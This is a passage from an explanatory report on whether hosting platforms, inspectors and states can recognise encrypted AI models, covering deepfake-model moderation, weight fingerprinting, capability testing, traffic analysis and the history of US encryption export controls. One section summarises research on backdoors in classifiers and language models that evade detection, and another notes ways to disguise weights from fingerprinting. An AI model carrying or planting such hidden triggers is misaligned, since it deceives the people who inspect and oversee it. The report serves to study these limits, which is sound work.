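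As a compromise, a platform could accept encrypted models only from organisations whose identity it has verified. Signed headers would make this fairly easy to administer. The hospital could probably qualify, but an anonymous hobbyist with an equally innocent reason for encrypting a model could not. The main risk is that an attacker could take over a trusted publisher's account and upload files under that publisher's name, which is one of the threats that Siddiq and colleagues consider.

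### Names, accounts and reports

The platform can also judge an upload by who posted it, how they describe it and what other people report about it. Encryption doesn't affect these checks, but that doesn't mean they work well in practice. The best-documented example involves files that weren't encrypted.

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models designed to imitate real people. It acted under pressure from payment companies and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Many users had been using these models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of the models, and a group of users set out to save copies. That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that the group had moved more than 5,000 models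 to Hugging Face.

The uploaders gave the models names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not find them. Users instead entered a model's old name, old Civitai link or SHA-256 hash on a separate website, which gave them the Hugging Face address. The reporter located the models the same way, using a list of deleted models and their hashes from two researchers at the University of Zurich.

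Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its policy prohibited sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly prohibit models of real people, so it was not obvious that all of the models broke its rules. A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described some much clearer cases. These models had openly pornographic file names, and one depicted a teenage-looking version of an actress. Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses, and the company removed only some of the models and left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open. A spokeswoman said the team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and invited people to report it.

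Hash matching could have worked here because the files were unencrypted, the archive indexed them by hash, and a list of hashes existed. Hugging Face could have searched for exact copies of everything Civitai had deleted if it had obtained the list and decided that the models broke its rules.

If the uploaders had encrypted each model, the hashes on the list would have been useless. But the archive would have had to give its visitors the keys as well as the links, and Hugging Face could have collected the keys from the same pages. The group could instead have kept the keys to itself, but any of the hundreds of members of its Discord channel could have passed them on. A sender who wants to reach thousands of strangers has to tell them what the file is and how to open it, so the platform has a good chance of finding out too. The platform is much less likely to find out when two people share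 one file and exchange the key in private.

Descriptions are most useful when uploaders have no reason to hide. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified over 34,000 downloadable models intended to produce images of identifiable people, the great majority of them on Civitai before or around the time of its ban. It also analysed the information published with the models to see whether the creators acknowledged, encouraged or discouraged sexual uses. Once a platform starts deleting models because of their descriptions, uploaders are likely to write vaguer ones, as the Civitai group did.

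Decisions based on reports can also be inconsistent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that Hugging Face had taken down models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing while similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. A platform that relies on complaints will tend to act on the models that get reported, and it may remove legitimate ones if the complaints are false. If the file is encrypted, the platform can't settle the dispute by examining its contents.

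Hugging Face can observe much more when it runs a model itself. Its "Spaces" run models on computers the company provides, and visitors use them through a web browser. An encrypted model has to be decrypted there before it can work, and the visitor's request and the finished image both pass through the Space. A filter there could check both without examining the weights.

Bouchaud and Semenzin used a language model to review the code of popular Spaces. They found that 3 per cent checked the images or videos they produced, and none checked what users asked for. The researchers also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error message. Of 1,081 requests, 73 per cent were sexual, and most of those asked to undress or sexualise a person in a photograph.

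Hugging Face has reportedly said that filtering requests or results across the whole platform would not be technically possible. In a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company whether it had tried and what had prevented it. Bouchaud and Semenzin's experiment doesn't show whether such filtering is possible. They could easily record requests because they had written the Spaces themselves, whereas Hugging Face would have to do it for 1.5 million Spaces written by other people. Even a perfect filter would cover only models running on the company's own computers, because Hugging Face can't see the requests or results when someone runs a downloaded model at home.

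## If the file were readable, would inspection show what the model can do?

With the key to an encrypted model, a platform could read every number in it, as it already can for most of the files it stores. It could then usually tell whether the file is a known model or a modified copy of one. It would learn much less about what an unfamiliar model can do, and some behaviour can go undetected in every practical test.

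### Recognising a known model

Since a hash identifies only exact copies, the next way to recognize a modified model is by its design, such as the number of layers. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows that a program can read this from the header without downloading the weights. But developers often copy a successful design. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) lists seven models that other developers trained from scratch using the same design as Meta's Llama 2 7B. A platform that enforced a ban on Llama 2 by checking the design would remove all seven by mistake.

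Hugging Face has a field where uploaders can name the model they started from, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) found that over 60 per cent of models on the site document no parent model.

The weights are better evidence. Training starts from random numbers, so two models that developers train separately end up with unrelated weights even if the design is identical. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly, and quantisation rounds it. A simple comparison treats the weights of two models as long lists, a and b, and computes their cosine similarity:

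similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Identical lists score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a 4-bit GGUF copy of the model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, samples the same positions in every model and combines the cosine similarity with three other measures. Checking a model with 7 billion parameters takes about two minutes and 100 to 300 MB of downloads, compared with roughly 15 GB for the whole file. They tested the tool on 15 models from Hugging Face whose origins the developers had documented, with 8 candidate parents. They scored 13 of these models, and the tool picked the right parent every time. It also raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between models from different families.

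Bin Adil and Aamir had set the other two models aside as known hard cases. The tool found no match for SOLAR 10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. It gave no verdict on a model quantised with GPTQ, although it ranked the true parent first. Thirteen models is a small test, and Bin Adil and Aamir interpret the perfect score only as "no errors at this scale".

*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 128 models derived from 8 base models. A block of weights amplifies some patterns in its input much more than others. The researchers summarised this unevenness as one number per block and compared the numbers layer by layer. Matching each derived model to the most similar base model identified its true base in 126 of the 128 cases (98.44 per cent). The errors were mainly between versions 0.1 and 0.2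 of Mistral 7B, which are closely related.

Every model in that test had a parent among the eight, so the test did not show whether the program can recognise a model that has none there. A platform would constantly need to do this, and the scores suggest it is harder than picking the right parent. Llama 2 7B scored 0.92 against the original Llama 7B, though the study counts the two as unrelated. A copy of Llama 2 scored only 0.89 after the researchers had set 30 per cent of its weights to zero, a common way of shrinking a model, so any cut-off low enough to catch that copy would also wrongly match the two unrelated models.

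An uploader may also disguise a model, for example by reordering its internal units, which does not change what it computes. When Thakur and Khoury did this to fine-tuned versions of four well-known models, cosine similarity lost more than 93 per cent of its signal each time. Their own measure is designed to ignore the order of the units, and its scores did not change. In comparisons with Llama 2, two lightly modified versions scored more than 0.99 and the seven lookalikes less than 0.001. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 much further on program code, scored 0.336. That is still a clear match, but it shows that heavy retraining weakens the evidence. In a test on small networks, a deliberate attempt to erase the signal reduced the model's performance by between 1.5 and 12 per cent.

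None of these methods can recognise distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. The new model may behave much like the old one, but it does not reuse the old one's weights. Distilled models in Thakur and Khoury's tests scored about 0.002, the same as unrelated models. A government that wanted its ban on a company's models to cover such imitations would need other evidence, such as the developer's training records.

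The methods are also better at identifying a model's family than at distinguishing models within it. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) concludes that existing fingerprints don't capture both the differences between families and the finer ones among models with the same base. The inspector also needs a reference to compare the file with. Anyone can download an open-weight model for this purpose, but a platform would need the developer's help to recognise a stolen copy of a private model. The developer could presumably supply a fingerprint instead of the weights, since a modelDNA fingerprint takes up only about 1.5 MB.

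Developers can still dispute a match. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between parts of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, and Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's. Zhang and colleagues later compared the same two models using their own measure and got 0.91, against 0.30 for an older Qwen model. The agreement between two different methods is fairly strong evidence of a connection. But a similarity score doesn't show which model came first or whether anyone broke a licence.

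### Why reading the weights is not enough

Reading a decrypted model file would not show an inspector whether the model can write malware, because that ability depends on huge numbers of weights in combination, and a single weight of 0.013 means nothing alone. A decrypted document is easier to inspect because any instructions for making a weapon would be in text the inspector can read.

The weights give some indication of a model's general quality. Zhang and colleagues took 499 models with known scores on four standard tests and predicted each model's scores from the three models with the most similar weights. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the predictions were off by about 2 points on average, while the actual scores ranged from 23 to 71.

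This prediction works only because somebody had already tested the similar models. It would also be a poor way to detect a dangerous addition. The researchers chose their measure because it hardly changes when someone fine-tunes a model, which makes it good for tracing a model's parent. If someone fine-tuned a harmless model to write malware, the measure would probably give nearly the same prediction as before.

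### What testing takes

Inspectors therefore have to run the model, give it tasks and grade the results. In July 2026 the British and American government AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), did this for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, looking only at its ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models achieved a full exploit in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 did well enough in a simulated network that the testers concluded it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result may overstate what the model could do in practice.

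The institutes said Kimi K3's weights were still to be published, so they evidently didn't need the published file to test the model. A tester only needs a way to run the model. Being able to read the file matters for a platform because it can't run an encrypted upload without the key.

Each kind of ability needs its own tests. CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, separately on cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. None of these tests would reveal whether a model can produce sexual images of a real person. Experts have to decide which dangers to look for, write realistic tasks, connect the model to suitable software and check whether a failure came from the model or from the set-up.

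The computing needed to test a model is also expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one AI agent (a model that uses software tools to complete tasks) through eight sets of tests at roughly $800 in fees. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through a popular set of programming tasks costs several hundred dollars, and a more demanding set cost over $2,200 for the most expensive model.

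Testing the roughly 2.1 million models that Siddiq and colleagues reported on Hugging Face in January 2026 would cost about $1.7 billion at $800 each. That price is too high for most of the models, because many are small and some only do things like recognise speech. But it doesn't include experts' time. If an expert spent one hour on each model, the work would take about 1,200 years of full-time work. The site also gained more than 4,000 models a day between January and July, and spending an hour on each new one would occupy over 500 people.

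A platform could reduce the work by testing only the largest and most popular models and using fingerprints to group the rest into families. This would be a sensible use of a limited budget, since a fine-tuned copy of a very small model is unlikely to be good at hacking. But it would miss a rarely downloaded copy of a powerful model that someone had fine-tuned for a harmful purpose.

Even thorough testing is better at confirming a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. If a model completes a dangerous task, the tester knows it can, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or a little more training. Developers can also train a model to hide an ability until someone prompts it in a particular way.

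### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A hidden response of this kind is called a backdoor, and it can be impossible to detect in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank's own tests show nothing unusual, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

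In the black-box version, the bank can submit as many applications as it likes but can't look inside the model. The company adds a component that checks part of each application for a valid digital signature. Ordinary applications almost never contain one, so the model behaves normally. The company can produce a signature with its private key and hide it in the least significant digits of an application's numbers. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application that sets off the backdoor.

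This version works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Reading the weights might expose the backdoor, because the researchers made no attempt to hide the component that checks signatures, but it would not help the bank find a working trigger. Further training might not remove the backdoor, because the researchers proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged.

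The white-box version hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It resembles the inspector's game for encrypted files, except that the referee hands over either an honestly trained model or one with a backdoor. No efficient algorithm can tell the two apart noticeably better than guessing. The company uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from.

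This stronger guarantee needs stronger assumptions, and the 2022 proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. For the other type, the proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that no efficient method can find a faint pattern in noisy data when it affects only a few of the many measurements. The white-box backdoor is also easier to steal. The company triggers it by adding the same secret to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out the secret.

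Later papers extend the white-box result to more realistic models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends it to image classifiers that have already been trained, again assuming that sparse PCA is hard. Three existing detection methods had an average advantage of 0.12 over guessing. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers a class of networks with many layers, and its backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector with unlimited computing power. However, the first layer has to be a fixed set of random numbers, and the backdoor only lets the trainer find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. The paper also points out a weakness in the 2022 lattice version, where people without the key can find misleading inputs at least as effective as the company's.

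For language models the results are weaker. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) guarantees that a backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who can read the weights, for models that have been obfuscated, meaning their workings are cryptographically scrambled. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical. An obfuscated model would also look odd on a hosting site, though that wouldn't prove it had a backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another design in which nobody without the secret can trigger the hidden behaviour, even with all the weights, though an inspector might still notice something strange in the model.

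Some recent results favour the inspector. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only plant a backdoor by mislabelling training examples has no cryptographic advantage over a defender with equally many labelled examples. The training program has to learn from the attacker's examples which inputs are triggers, so the defender could run the same program and learn the same rule. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. A platform inspecting an unfamiliar upload would rarely have such examples, though, and the proof doesn't cover uploaders who control the whole file and could edit the weights directly.

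*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it, but this depends on the task the model performs. It would help someone who wants to use a suspicious classifier safely, but not a platform trying to decide whether to host it.

These proofs rule out a general scanner that could certify any model as free of hidden behaviour. However, most of them are about classifiers that give a wrong answer when triggered, which are very different from a chatbot that conceals an ability to write malware. Nor do they mean that many models on Hugging Face contain undetectable backdoors.

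An inspector with the key to the 15 GB file could check its hash and compare its weights with known models in minutes, and would very probably recognise the banned model or an ordinary fine-tuned copy of it. If nothing matched, the inspector would still know the model's design and size and could start testing it, which would take days. A dangerous result would be good grounds for removing the file, but a harmless one would be weak evidence that the model is safe, particularly if the uploader had expected the tests.

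## Can a network operator or a state recognise a model download in transit?

A network operator carrying an encrypted model download can see the source, timing and size of the packets, but it cannot open or test the file. This information is often enough to recognise a download from a well-known site and narrow down which public model it might be, but it is of little use when both the file and the server are unfamiliar.

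### What TLS leaves visible

Every packet carries the internet addresses of the sender and the recipient. The first message of a TLS connection, called the Client Hello, normally also contains the server's name in plaintext, so that a machine hosting many websites can connect the user to the right one. To find the server's address, the user's device usually first looks up the name in the Domain Name System (DNS), and the network operator can read that request too unless the device encrypts it.

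The server's name is especially useful for spotting downloads from Hugging Face, which uses separate servers to deliver files. A reply in its user forum, under the heading *How to get a list of all Huggingface download redirections to whitelist?*, lists two that a corporate firewall must allow, cas-server.xethub.hf.co and transfer.xethub.hf.co. According to another forum page, *Download via Xet*, Hugging Face added a table of such names to its official documentation in July 2026. The table is meant to help administrators allow downloads, but an operator could just as easily use it to log or block them. This would affect datasets as well as models, since both come from these servers.

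Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), which became an official internet standard in March 2026, hides the server's name. The browser gets a public key for the site through DNS and encrypts the real name with it. The readable part of the message contains only a public name, which a large hosting company may use for more than a million sites.

Most connections did not use Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) in the latest large measurements, which were taken before the standard was final (Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, 2026, *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*). In February 2025, 8.2 per cent of 13.4 million domains offered ECH, and Cloudflare accounted for 99.99 per cent of them. Support was much more common in browsers than on websites. About one in five Firefox users made at least one ECH connection on a typical day in mid-2025, but these totalled only about 180 million connections a day. More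 than 60 billion a day carried a dummy ECH field, which browsers include so that a censor can't block ECH without also blocking ordinary traffic.

A site that offers ECH can still expose its domain name. When Hajda and colleagues loaded pages from 150,778 domains that advertised ECH, 8.9 per cent exposed a name under the same domain, often because a secondary server for images or other data did not support ECH. A model download could expose the site's name in the same way if it contacts one server to look up the file and another to fetch it.

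States can also block connections whose server names they can't read. Russia blocks opening messages that contain Cloudflare's shared ECH name, according to Hajda and colleagues, while China and Iran appear to interfere with encrypted DNS instead. Some network specialists also have concerns about ECH. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) discusses what it means for operators that use server names to filter content or detect threats.

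### Estimating the size of the file

TLS sends data in pieces called records. In TLS 1.3, the current version, a record carries at most 16,384 bytes of data and typically adds 22 more: a 5-byte header, 1 byte for the type of content and a 16-byte value that reveals tampering. For the 15-billion-byte model:

15,000,000,000 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 915,528 records

915,528 × 22 = 20,141,616 bytes

The operator would therefore count about 15.02 GB, or 0.13 per cent more than the file. It can correct for the difference by counting the records and subtracting 22 bytes for each, because each header gives the length of its record in plaintext. This would still work if the server used records of 4,096 bytes, although TLS would then add about 81 million bytes. The remainder would be the file plus a small amount of data for each request. TLS 1.3 lets a server pad its records, however, which would make the estimate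 too high.

The operator can then look for a file of that size in a public catalogue. Hugging Face held nearly 45 million gigabytes of data in 2 million repositories when it published *From Chunks to Blocks*, but the operator needs only the file sizes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. As with a stored file, a matching size would usually point only to a family of models, and some unrelated datasets may be about the same size.

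### Why the count can be wrong

The simple calculation assumes that the server sends the whole file once, exactly as the site lists it. But according to Hugging Face's *Xorb Formation & Serialization Format*, the site's newer download system divides files into chunks of about 64 kibibytes (65,536 bytes) and packs these into blocks of up to 64 mebibytes. The 15 GB model would become about 229,000 chunks in at least 200 blocks if compression did not shrink any of the chunks.

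Many chunks do compress, and one method is designed for the kind of numbers models contain. If that method worked as well as Zstd did on Llama 3.1, the operator would see about 11.7 GB instead of 15 GB. An operator that assumed 2 bytes per parameter would then look for a model with 5.8 billion parameters instead of 7.5 billion.

The operator could also correct for compression, because the uploader's software compresses each chunk once and later users receive the same compressed data. Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* explains that the user's software first requests instructions from the platform for rebuilding the file, which list every block needed and which bytes to fetch from each. For a public model, the operator could make the same request and add up the bytes without downloading the weights.

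Differences between users are harder to correct for. The software can keep chunks from earlier downloads, so someone who already has a similar model may fetch only the parts that differ. If a chunk occurs twice in a file, the software needs to download it only once. A user may also request part of a file, or lose the connection and resume the next day. The software fetches blocks in parallel streams and varies the number of streams with network conditions, so the operator has to add up the right streams and leave out anything else the user is downloading. A close match is still good evidence, but because of these differences, the lack of a match doesn't show that the user downloaded something else.

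Encrypting the model before uploading it would make the count more accurate. Ciphertext doesn't compress, so Hugging Face would store the chunks as they are, and the amount sent would be very close to the listed size unless the sender had padded the file. But the match would only lead the operator to a catalogue entry with an uninformative name, such as "backup.bin".

### What the experiments tested

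Research on recognising encrypted traffic has focused on websites. A web page typically loads dozens of text files, images and scripts, and their number, order and size form a pattern that TLS doesn't hide. An observer records many visits to each page of interest and trains a program to recognise its pattern.

The results depend heavily on which other pages the user might visit. In a "closed-world" test, the user visits only pages on which the observer has trained the program, so the program only has to pick the most likely one. An "open-world" test is more realistic because it adds pages the program has never seen. *k-fingerprinting* (Hayes and Danezis, 2015) reports a large open-world test on Tor, a network that hides which sites its users visit. The test covered 30 monitored sites and included visits to 100,000 other pages. The program correctly identified 85 per cent of visits to the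 monitored sites and mistook as few as 0.02 per cent of the other pages for monitored ones.

Encrypting DNS doesn't prevent this kind of recognition. Siby, Juarez and colleagues (2019), in *Encrypted DNS ⟹ Privacy?*, collected encrypted lookups for 1,500 web pages, plus 5,000 more for an open-world test. Their program identified pages about as accurately as earlier attacks on the web traffic itself, using 124 times less data. It was less accurate when the user's location, software or DNS provider differed from those in the training data. An operator monitoring millions of households would face many such differences.

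In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified language models from encrypted traffic with 97.7 per cent accuracy, but they did not test downloads. They ran ten open-weight models on their own server and sent each model 60 prompts 100 times, making 60,000 conversations in all. The server sent each answer a few characters at a time, as chatbots usually do. A classifier then used only the size, direction and timing of the packets to predict which of the ten models had written the answer, a task on which guessing would have been right 10 per cent of the time.

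This was a closed-world test, so the classifier never had to recognise that an answer came from a model outside the known set. With 20 models, accuracy fell to 92.2 per cent. In a separate test, adding instructions around the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent.

The benchmark is of little use for judging downloads, because a download gives an operator different evidence. The classifier relied mainly on how the answers were split into bursts of data, and was only about 23 per cent accurate when it used the total amount of data alone. In a download, the total is the operator's main clue, since the file has the same length each time and the speed depends mostly on the network. The classifier could also tell apart two models with the same underlying design, one of which had extra training in scientific reasoning. Their weight files would probably be almost the same size, so an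 operator might well be unable to distinguish their downloads. Traffic analysis may therefore be better at identifying a model that someone uses over a network than one they have downloaded to use at home.

### Blocking whatever looks random

Between November 2021 and March 2023, China's national internet censorship system, the Great Firewall, blocked connections because their data looked random. The blocking was aimed at programs such as Shadowsocks, which people in China use to reach banned websites. These programs encrypt every byte they send, whereas a TLS connection begins with readable data.

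Wu, Sippe and colleagues worked out the rules by sending test data from rented servers in China to servers in the United States (*How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, 2023). In one experiment, they sent packets containing a single byte repeated 100 times, and tried all 256 possible bytes. Forty triggered blocking. A byte is 8 bits, each 0 or 1, and all forty had exactly four 1s.

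The firewall counted the 1s in the first packet the user's device sent. Random data has four 1s per byte on average, while ordinary traffic usually has fewer. The opening TLS message from one version of the Chrome browser, for example, averaged 1.56. The firewall treated a packet as suspicious if the average was between 3.4 and 4.6. A random 50-byte packet has 400 bits, about 200 of which will be 1s, and it would fall within the suspicious range (170 to 230) more than 99 per cent of the time.

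This test is much cruder than measuring entropy, but it is very fast. The firewall also exempted packets that began like TLS or unencrypted web traffic, or that contained enough readable text. It blocked the rest without needing to recognise any particular program.

An ordinary download from Hugging Face would have been exempt because it uses TLS, even if the file itself was encrypted. According to a 2024 presentation by Wu and colleagues, 89 per cent of the connections that the researchers monitored at an American university were exempt for this reason. The rule could have blocked someone who sent an encrypted model through a program like Shadowsocks, but it could just as easily have blocked someone who sent a holiday photograph that way.

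To estimate the harm to ordinary users, Wu and colleagues applied the rules to 1.7 billion connections at the university, without blocking any. The rules would have blocked about 0.6 per cent of them, or 9.7 million. Nearly all of these were probably false positives. Many began with the same few bytes, which suggests they came from ordinary programs that start every connection the same way, since random data would hardly ever repeat those bytes.

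The firewall applied the rules to only about 26 per cent of connections to the addresses it monitored, apparently at random. These addresses belonged mainly to popular data centres that rent out servers, and 98 per cent of the 5.5 million addresses tested were unaffected. After detecting a suspicious connection, the firewall blocked further connections from that user to the same port on the server for up to three minutes. Wu and colleagues suggest that checking only a quarter of connections saved computing power and reduced the number of innocent connections blocked.

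This form of blocking stopped between 7 and 15 March 2023, according to a follow-up by Wu and colleagues. They retested 142,827 addresses that the firewall had previously affected and attributed the roughly 6,000 that still appeared blocked to network faults. The blocking had begun two days before a major Communist Party meeting and ended within two days of the close of the parliamentary session that re-elected Xi Jinping as president. These political events may explain the timing, but the researchers could not see the decisions behind it.

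The firewall's later measures against encrypted connections include reading the names of the sites that users visit. Many sites now use QUIC, a newer protocol that encrypts even its opening message. But anyone watching the connection can work out the key to that message, as Zohaib and colleagues explain in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*. They report that since 7 April 2024 the firewall has decrypted these messages on a large scale and blocked connections to listed domains. *On Russia’s Early Introduction of QUIC SNI Censorship* (Heitmann, Niere and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia once blocked all QUIC connections to other countries and later began filtering them by name as well. A state could use this method to block a model-hosting site, but it could not learn from the name which file a user wanted.

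### Why a 0.6 per cent error rate is high

An error rate of 0.6 per cent sounds low, but most alarms will be false if the traffic a state is looking for is rare. Hayes and Danezis give a formula for the share of alarms that are correct:

share correct = (t × p) / (t × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a state wants to find people sending encrypted models over connections that look random. Here p is the share of all connections that the state wants to find, t is the share of those that the filter flags, and f is the share of other connections that it flags by mistake. The table assumes that the filter flags every connection the state wants to find (t = 1) and 0.6 per cent of the others (f = 0.006).

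| Model transfers among all connections | Correct alarms per million connections | False alarms per million connections | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 5,940 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,994 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 5,999 | 1.6% |

Probably far fewer than 1 in 10,000 connections carry an encrypted model, because most are brief exchanges for web pages and apps. The filter would also flag everyone who used a program like Shadowsocks to read the news, so its error rate in detecting encrypted models would be higher than 0.6 per cent.

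Checking only a quarter of connections, as the Great Firewall did, reduces the number of false alarms but not the proportion of alarms that are false, because the filter also misses three quarters of its real targets. Focusing on traffic that is more likely to contain targets does lower that proportion. The firewall concentrated on data centres where people were likely to run the programs it was meant to block. A state looking for models could ignore transfers smaller than a few gigabytes, which would exclude nearly all web browsing, but it would still have to distinguish models from backups, games and films.

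A more accurate filter also helps. With the rates that Hayes and Danezis measured for websites (t = 0.85 and f = 0.0002), about 30 per cent of alarms would be correct at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. That might justify examining a flagged connection more closely, but a state that automatically blocked every flagged connection would be wrong more than twice as often as right.

### Torrents and memory cards

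People can also share a model without a hosting platform. In BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer system, users download pieces of a file from one another. Somebody first publishes a small description of the file, which includes its name, its size and hashes for checking the pieces. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model through BitTorrent.

An operator watching for connections to Hugging Face's servers would miss a torrent download, because the pieces come from many other users' computers. But anyone with a public torrent's identifier, including an official, can join and collect the internet addresses of other participants. The official can also download the file and examine it. If the publisher encrypted it first, the official can still list who is sharing it, but needs the key to find out what it is. If a small group keeps the identifier to itself, an outsider has no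 easy way to join.

A model can also be carried on a memory card or drive, which a network operator cannot detect. The 15 GB model fits on a 16 GB card, and a 1-terabyte drive could hold 66 such models. A customs officer could find the card and copy its contents, but if they were encrypted, the officer could learn no more from them than a hosting platform can from an encrypted upload. Searching travellers for memory cards would also turn up many that hold only personal files, such as holiday photographs.

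### Known files and unknown ones

Suppose an internet provider's customer downloads about 15 GB from transfer.xethub.hf.co in one evening, and the amount matches a family of public models. The provider can't be sure which model it was, but a government with the legal power could ask Hugging Face. The user's software sends the platform the file's hash and an access token before the download starts, so the platform can record which file was requested with each token. A government that gets these records can identify the file without traffic analysis.

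The second customer downloads from a rented server that isn't listed in any catalogue. The provider knows the server's address, the time and the approximate size of the download, which could all fit either an encrypted model or a company's nightly backup. A larger database of known models would not help, because the file's owner has never published the file's size or linked it to a model. The government would need the key or a decrypted copy to find out what the file contains.

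## What happened when the United States controlled the export of encryption?

Until 2000 the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software. The restrictions didn't stop determined people abroad from getting it, but they probably kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years. The software is now free and available almost everywhere, so anyone can easily hide a model from a hosting platform. Whether controls on AI models would have the same effects as the encryption controls depends on how similar the two technologies are.

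### PGP and the Munitions List

In the early 1990s encryption software was on the US Munitions List, which consists mostly of weapons, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Licences were hard to get for encryption that the government couldn't easily break, as the programmer Philip Zimmermann (1995) complained in *Author's preface to the book*. *CDT Policy Post No.34* (Seiger, 1996), a bulletin from the civil-liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology, gave the legal limit for exports as 40-bit keys.

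Officials worried that terrorists and drug smugglers would use encryption to hide their plans, and that its spread would cut the government off from information it needed for national security. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department agency that later ran the controls, made this case in its 1999 report *Encryption (Section 742.15)*.

Zimmermann wrote PGP, a program for encrypting email and files. In 1991 a crime bill in the US Senate included a non-binding resolution that makers of communications equipment should give the government a way to read encrypted messages. Zimmermann feared that strong encryption would soon be illegal, so he released PGP for free that June, before the resolution was defeated, hoping it would become too widespread to suppress. Somebody posted it to Usenet, an international network of discussion groups, and people abroad began using it.

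The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of illegal export. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for another programmer's lawsuit, he said that customs officers detained him at an airport near Washington in November 1994 and questioned him without a lawyer. He maintained that he had not put PGP on the internet himself.

On 11 January 1996 the US Attorney in northern California closed the case without charging anyone. Prosecutors gave no reason and warned people not to infer a change of policy, according to IEEE Cipher's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). Seiger pointed out that the decision left it unclear whether posting software online could break the export rules. By then PGP was the most widely used program of its kind in the world. Zimmermann thought the investigation had helped by making the program famous.

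### Exporting a program as a book

The government treated printed code differently from the same code on a disk. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable instructions from which a computer can build the program, as a $55 book in a typeface suitable for scanning. The publisher had asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exempt from the controls, and later wrote again to say that it would go ahead if it got no answer within ten days. The department did not reply, and Zimmermann heard informally that the agencies involved could not agree.

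The State Department had already allowed the export of another book of encryption code. But it ruled that a floppy disk containing essentially the same code was a defence article, and the engineer Phil Karn challenged that decision in court.

In December 1996, a Commerce Department rule explicitly exempted printed source code from the export controls but covered the same code on a disk or CD-ROM. The government reserved the right to restrict printed code that people could scan. A witness quoted the rule in the U.S. Congress' *1997 Congressional Hearings* (1997).

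In 1997 a group of activists used the exemption. They bought the source code of PGP 5 in the United States as 12 printed volumes containing 6,000 pages, took them to Norway and scanned them, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. They had to proofread the result, because a single misread character can stop a program from working. That August the code appeared on a University of Oslo website, according to IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported*. An electronic copy had already reached a server in the Netherlands, presumably illegally, so the scanning gave people in Europe a lawful copy of code they could already get.

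### How strong were the 40-bit versions?

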